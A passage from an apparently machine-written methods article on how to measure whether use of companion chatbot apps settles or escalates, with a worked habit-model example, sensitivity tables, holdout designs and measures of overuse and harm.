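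Testing whether use falls back to its usual level after an increase is harder to justify. A free month of premium features would raise use, but researchers shouldn't encourage people to use more of something that may be harming them. They could offer it only to light users who show no signs of overuse, or study promotions that the company already gives to random users.

### People who leave the app and people who leave the study

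Someone who deletes the app should stay in the average, counted as zero minutes a day. Leaving these people out can make a harmful change look harmless. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a streaming service that adds adverts between streams, starting from 14 days of clicks from 41,768 real users. The simulated adverts drove people away and reduced the total number of clicks the service could expect from its users. Clicks on adverts per active user did not reveal this loss, because they rose in the first week and then returned almost to normal.

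Grouping people by how many days they have used a product causes a similar problem. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, point out that anyone who reaches a fifth day of use is likely to be among the most loyal users. A trend from the first day to the fifth may therefore reflect less loyal users dropping out rather than any change in individual behaviour. For measures such as time spent, they suggest recording a zero for every period in which a person doesn't use the product.

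Recording zero minutes is wrong, however, for someone who stops sending data but may still be using the app. Suppose the comparison group averages 90 minutes a day. Some weeks after the payments, 80 of every 100 people in the payment group are still in the study, and they average 83 minutes, so the gap seems to be 7 minutes. If the missing 20 are back at 90 minutes, the true gap is 5.6 minutes. If they have all deleted the app, it is 23.6 minutes. If they now average 125 minutes, the payment group uses the app slightly more than the comparison group.

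The best protection is to keep nearly everyone in the study. Allcott and colleagues lost fewer than 6% of participants after telling them which group they were in. Before revealing the groups, they ran two surveys so that unreliable people would drop out early. Just before the reveal, they asked people to either leave or commit to finishing. They also held back most of the participation fee until the end. Permission to collect account records for a year, even from people who stop answering surveys, would also help.

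### A worked example

Suppose that people in the comparison group use the companion app for a steady 90 minutes a day. The payments cut use by 40 minutes a day for three weeks. In the next three-week period the payment group still uses the app 12 minutes less than the comparison group, and in the period after that, 7 minutes less. (All these figures are invented.)

The earlier model of habit and temptation turns these gaps into estimates of $r$, the share of the habit stock that survives each period, and $L$, the minutes of use that each minute of stock adds. Call the three gaps $G_0 = 40$, $G_1 = 12$ and $G_2 = 7$. After the paid period, the payment group's habit stock is lower by $rG_0$, so

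$$G_1 = L\,rG_0.$$

One period later, part of that shortfall survives, and the 12 minutes people didn't use in the meantime add to it:

$$G_2 = L\,(rG_1 + r^2G_0).$$

Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging gives the formulas that Allcott and colleagues use:

$$r = \frac{G_2}{G_1} - \frac{G_1}{G_0} = \frac{7}{12} - \frac{12}{40} = 0.283, \qquad L = \frac{G_1}{rG_0} = \frac{12}{0.283 \times 40} = 1.06.$$

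Each later gap is $r(1+L) = 0.58$ times the one before, so the predicted gaps for the following periods are 4.1, 2.4 and 1.4 minutes. In the model, use returns to its old level, and half of any gap closes in just under four weeks.

Now suppose that the self-set limits cut use by 15 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If the limits remove all temptation and nothing else, this is the immediate effect of temptation. The long-run effect is larger because less use now weakens the habit later. The multiplier is

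$$\frac{1}{1 - Lr/(1-r)} = 1 + \frac{G_1/G_0}{1 - G_2/G_1} = 1 + \frac{0.3}{0.417} = 1.72.$$

A simpler way to get 1.72 is to add up the gaps. If they keep shrinking at the same rate, they total $40 + 12 + 7 + 4.1 + \dots = 68.8$ minutes, which is 1.72 times the 40 minutes in the paid period. For every minute that the payments cut directly, habit cuts another 0.72 minutes later on.

Temptation therefore accounts for about $15 \times 1.72 = 26$ of the 90 minutes, and without it the average person would settle at 64 minutes. The researchers can check this by leaving the limits in place. The effect of the limits should grow from 15 minutes to 19.5 in the second period, 22 in the third and nearly 24 in the fourth. If the effect stays at 15 minutes or shrinks, as it did in the social media experiment, the researchers have no good reason to apply the multiplier, and 15 minutes is the safer estimate.

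### How small errors change the answer

These results depend heavily on the last and smallest gap. In the table, the first two gaps stay at 40 and 12 minutes, and only the third changes.

| Last gap (minutes) | $r$ | $L$ | Multiplier | Overuse (minutes a day) | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 2.57 | 1.51 | 23 | 2.4 weeks |
| 7 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 1.72 | 26 | 3.9 weeks |
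| 9 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 2.20 | 33 | 7.2 weeks |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 69 | 24 weeks |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.43 | None | None | Never |

An error of 2 minutes either way in the last gap changes the estimate of overuse modestly, but an error of 4 minutes upwards nearly triples it. If the last gap is 12 minutes, the gap has stopped shrinking, and the data no longer show that use returns. If it is below 3.6 minutes, $r$, the share of habit that survives, becomes negative. This is impossible, so the model must be wrong or the measurement too noisy. Errors in the middle gap matter less, because changing it to 10 or 14 minutes keeps the estimate between 25 and 28.

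Real trials have errors of this size. With 1,933 participants, Allcott and colleagues measured their last gap to within about 6 minutes either way. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 0.11 to 0.49 for $r$ and from 0.6 to 3.3 for $L$. With the same margin, a measured gap of 7 minutes in the companion-app trial could mean a true gap of anywhere from 1 to 13 minutes. Reducing the margin to 2 minutes would take about 16,000 participants, more than eight times as many.

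A longer push would also give a clearer result. The model predicts that if the payments lasted nine weeks instead of three, the habit would weaken further and the first two gaps afterwards would be about 23 and 13.5 minutes instead of 12 and 7. An error of 2 minutes would then matter about half as much. But payments would cost at least three times as much per person, and people are more likely to change something else in their lives over nine weeks.

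### Telling habit from lasting differences between people

Heavy users this month are usually heavy users next month, and researchers can mistake this persistence for habit. Suppose half of an app's users always spend 150 minutes a day on it because they love it, the other half always spend 30, and none of them has a habit. The gap between the two groups would stay at 120 minutes a day every month, so a researcher with only the usage records might conclude that habits never fade.

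Assigning the payments at random removes this confusion, because both groups then contain about the same mix of enthusiasts and casual users. If there is no habit and the payments change nothing else, the gap in use between the groups disappears when the payments end. Researchers without an experiment can compare each person's use with their own average, which removes lasting differences in taste. But this doesn't remove the effects of events that last several weeks, such as exams or a breakup, which can also make one week's use resemble the next.

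People may also differ in how they respond to the payments. Suppose that one person in ten permanently cuts use by 50 minutes a day, perhaps after finding that evenings are better without the app, and that everyone else returns quickly. Those permanent cuts add 5 minutes to every average gap, so the first two gaps could still be 12 and 7 minutes. Later gaps would be 5.6, 5.2 and eventually 5 minutes, rather than 4.1, 2.4 and eventually zero.

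By 18 weeks after the payments, the average gap would be about 5 minutes in this case, but less than 1 minute if everyone were slowly returning. A trial that stops after six weeks can't distinguish the two. Researchers should also compare the distribution of use in each group. A few people with very low use and many at their old level would suggest that some have left for good, whereas a small shift across the whole group would suggest that people are still returning to their old habit.

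Even a gap that shrinks steadily doesn't prove that people crave the app, because notifications may also bring them back. Researchers can partly test this by randomly withholding notifications from half of the payment group after the payments end. If use returns more slowly in that half, notifications are part of what brings people back.

### Separating changes in the user from changes in the product

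The model treats the app as fixed, but few companies will go a year without changing one. A company can get around this with a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on an old version or go without a particular feature while the app changes for everyone else. Holdouts can last for many years; Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users free of adverts since 2013, according to Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. In the published paper of that name, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared 53,083 users with and without adverts and found no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook.

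Suppose a company keeps 1% of a companion app's users on January's version as a holdout group, and everyone starts at 90 minutes a day. By December, average use is 110 minutes on the current version and 95 on the old one. The 5-minute rise in the holdout group must come from the users themselves or from outside factors such as the season, because that group never received the redesigns. The redesigns account for the other 15 minutes, which include both the immediate pull of the new features and any habit that has built up in response.

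To separate these, the company moves the holdout group to the current version. If their use rises at once to 102 minutes, the immediate pull is 7 minutes. The remaining 8 minutes are the difference between people with a year's exposure and people with almost none. Both groups are using the same version in the same week, so the difference must come from the users themselves.

Google has used this method to study search adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe showing two groups of users different versions for months, then showing both groups the same version in a "post-period". Any difference that remains comes from how the earlier versions changed the users. A post-period measures this effect only at the end, so each day they also compared users who had long seen the new version with a new random group who saw it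 only that day. Across ten changes to the adverts, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new steady level. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

These results show that average behaviour can settle after a product changes, but not that individuals settled, because the researchers measured only group averages. They also tracked browser cookies, which a person can delete or have on several devices.

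Newly exposed users may also behave unusually for a while. When Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news page with one that opened its Mail app, clicks rose by 28%. Sadeghi and colleagues found that the increase shrank rapidly each day, and believe confused users were clicking repeatedly to try to reach their email. In the companion-app example, a burst of curiosity could push the holdout group above 102 minutes in its first week, making the other group's habit look smaller than it is.

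Researchers often estimate the long-run effect by fitting a curve such as $f(t) = \gamma + \alpha e^{-\beta t}$, as Simionato and colleagues do. Here $t$ is time since exposure began, $\gamma$ is the level at which the effect settles, $\alpha$ is its initial distance from that level and $\beta$ is how fast that distance shrinks. The curve is useful for estimating where an effect will settle, but it always levels off when $\beta$ is positive, so a good fit to a few weeks of data is weak evidence that use will settle.

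Weeks of low use can leave a personalised feed or chatbot less well tailored to a person, so putting both groups on the same version may not make their experiences comparable. The company could save the product's memory of each person and their recommendations before the payments, then restore them afterwards for a random half of the payment group. If use returns faster in that half, part of the gap between the groups came from weaker personalisation.

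A feed also depends on the people who make its content. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) warns that a change to an online marketplace can disturb the whole system, which may take a long time to stabilise. If creators respond to a new ranking by making more addictive videos, those videos reach the holdout group too, so the comparison understates the effect of the change.

Outsiders rarely see the results of such experiments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent third party audit them. It also describes a 2024 Minnesota law that requires platforms to disclose product experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. The company would also have to ask both groups the same questions about overuse and harm, because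 hours of use alone don't show whether a product is better or just more tempting.

### Measuring overuse

The simplest measure compares people's use with the amount they call ideal. The answers vary sensibly between products. Allcott and colleagues found that the average participant wanted to cut Facebook use by 22% but didn't want to change their use of email or maps. The measure's weakness is that people give up nothing by stating an ideal. Someone may name the amount they would use the app if they had more friends and shorter working hours, rather than the amount they would choose in their current circumstances.

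Forecasts are harder to dismiss, because researchers can pay people for accuracy. But comparing forecasts with actual use measures only the overuse that people fail to expect. If someone wants to use the app for 60 minutes, expects to use it for 85 and uses it for 90, the forecast is off by 5 minutes, although the overuse is 30. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people foresaw about three quarters of their temptation. Paying for accuracy could also change behaviour, since a person might stop at 85 minutes to win the reward. This doesn't seem to have happened in their experiment, where offering $5 instead of $1 changed neither the forecasts nor actual use.

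Measuring demand for commitment devices misses people who don't foresee their overuse, because they see no reason to pay for a limit. Those who do foresee it may still refuse a limit in case they need the app during a bad night. Other people accept limits to please the researchers or because they misunderstand the choice. In the social media experiment, 58% of the people with limits would give up some money to keep them, and 20% would give up more than $10. Many also kept their limits for weeks, which politeness or confusion wouldn't easily explain.

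Regret is a useful outside check. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests that a platform is failing its users when meaningful numbers of them regret their time on it or report losing self-control. But reported regret depends on when researchers ask. A person may regret a late-night conversation with a chatbot when tired the next morning but be glad of it a week later. Embarrassment may also lead people to say they regret romantic role play that they would happily choose again.

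All four measures can miss overuse by people who don't know that a product is harming them. If a companion app slowly weakens people's friendships without their noticing, they will set generous limits, keep to them and regret nothing. Researchers could test for this by telling a random half of the participants what the trial had found about the app's effects and then letting everyone set new limits. If the informed half chose tighter limits than the other half, the original limits would have understated overuse.

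### Measuring harm

To measure harm, researchers have to compare how people fare at their usual level of use and at a lower one, which the random payments make possible. General well-being is the obvious outcome to measure, but any one product has only a small effect on it. A study needs about 1,900 people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, the gain people reported after using social media less. People also know whether they have cut down, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do.

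Sleep and time with others are more specific. A phone log shows when someone last touched the screen at night, but a person who closes a companion app at midnight may then watch television until two. For social contact, Zhao and colleagues sent participants short daily surveys about how many people they had interacted with and how long they had socialised. They also asked how satisfied people were with their social lives, because social time can include time with people they don't enjoy being with. None of these outcomes is enough on its own, since someone could sleep better without the app but feel lonelier.

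Separate ratings of wanting and liking, like those in the trial of warm and cold chatbots, can show whether people keep returning to something they no longer enjoy. But Kirk and colleagues note that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens, so wanting a chatbot more while liking it less is a warning sign but not a harm in itself. Because people can want to use a chatbot without noticing it, researchers should also record how often users open the app within a minute of a notification.

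The payment people demand for giving up the app is not a reliable measure of its benefit, because someone with a strong habit may demand more to make up for how unpleasant stopping is.

Harms that build up over years are the hardest to measure. Three weeks of lower use can't undo a year of neglected friendships, and the payment group may feel worse at first because they have given up some of the chatbot's company before anything has replaced it. The researchers could get a better measure by continuing to offer payments to a small random group for a year and surveying them every three months, though by then the group might have got used to the money.

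### Reading the results

The gap in use between the payment group and the comparison group shows whether use returns. Researchers should also track the comparison group's use over time, because the two groups can converge while both are rising. They should check that individuals in the comparison group stay near their own earlier levels, since a flat average can hide people moving in opposite directions. If the gap changes sign, the payment group is using the app more than before, perhaps because the break restored their interest, as in Saig and Rosenfeld's model. Weekly records would show this swing, but a single follow-up might fall just as the gap crossed zero, making use look settled.

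| Use after the payments | Overuse and harm | Path it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gap shrinks to zero; comparison group steady | People set and keep tighter limits; lower use makes them better off | Stable harmful level |
| Gap shrinks to zero; comparison group steady | People set and keep tighter limits; no clear gain from lower use | Stable overuse, with harm unproven |
| Gap shrinks to zero; comparison group steady | Informed people want no limits; lower use brings no gain | Steady use that suits the user |
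| Gap closes after a short push but not after a long one | Tighter limits wanted; lower use makes people better off | Two stable levels, the higher one harmful |
| Gap lasts for many months after any push | People are content at the lower level | Overuse that corrects itself after a break |
| Gap repeatedly changes sign; individuals swing between heavy use and none | Regret after heavy spells | Binges and breaks |
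| Comparison group keeps rising, even on a fixed version | Distance from ideal use grows | Escalation |
| Comparison group rises on new versions but stays flat on a fixed one | Depends on whether the new versions add value or temptation | A steady level that the product keeps moving |
| Both groups fall towards zero | Liking and wanting both fade | Loss of novelty |
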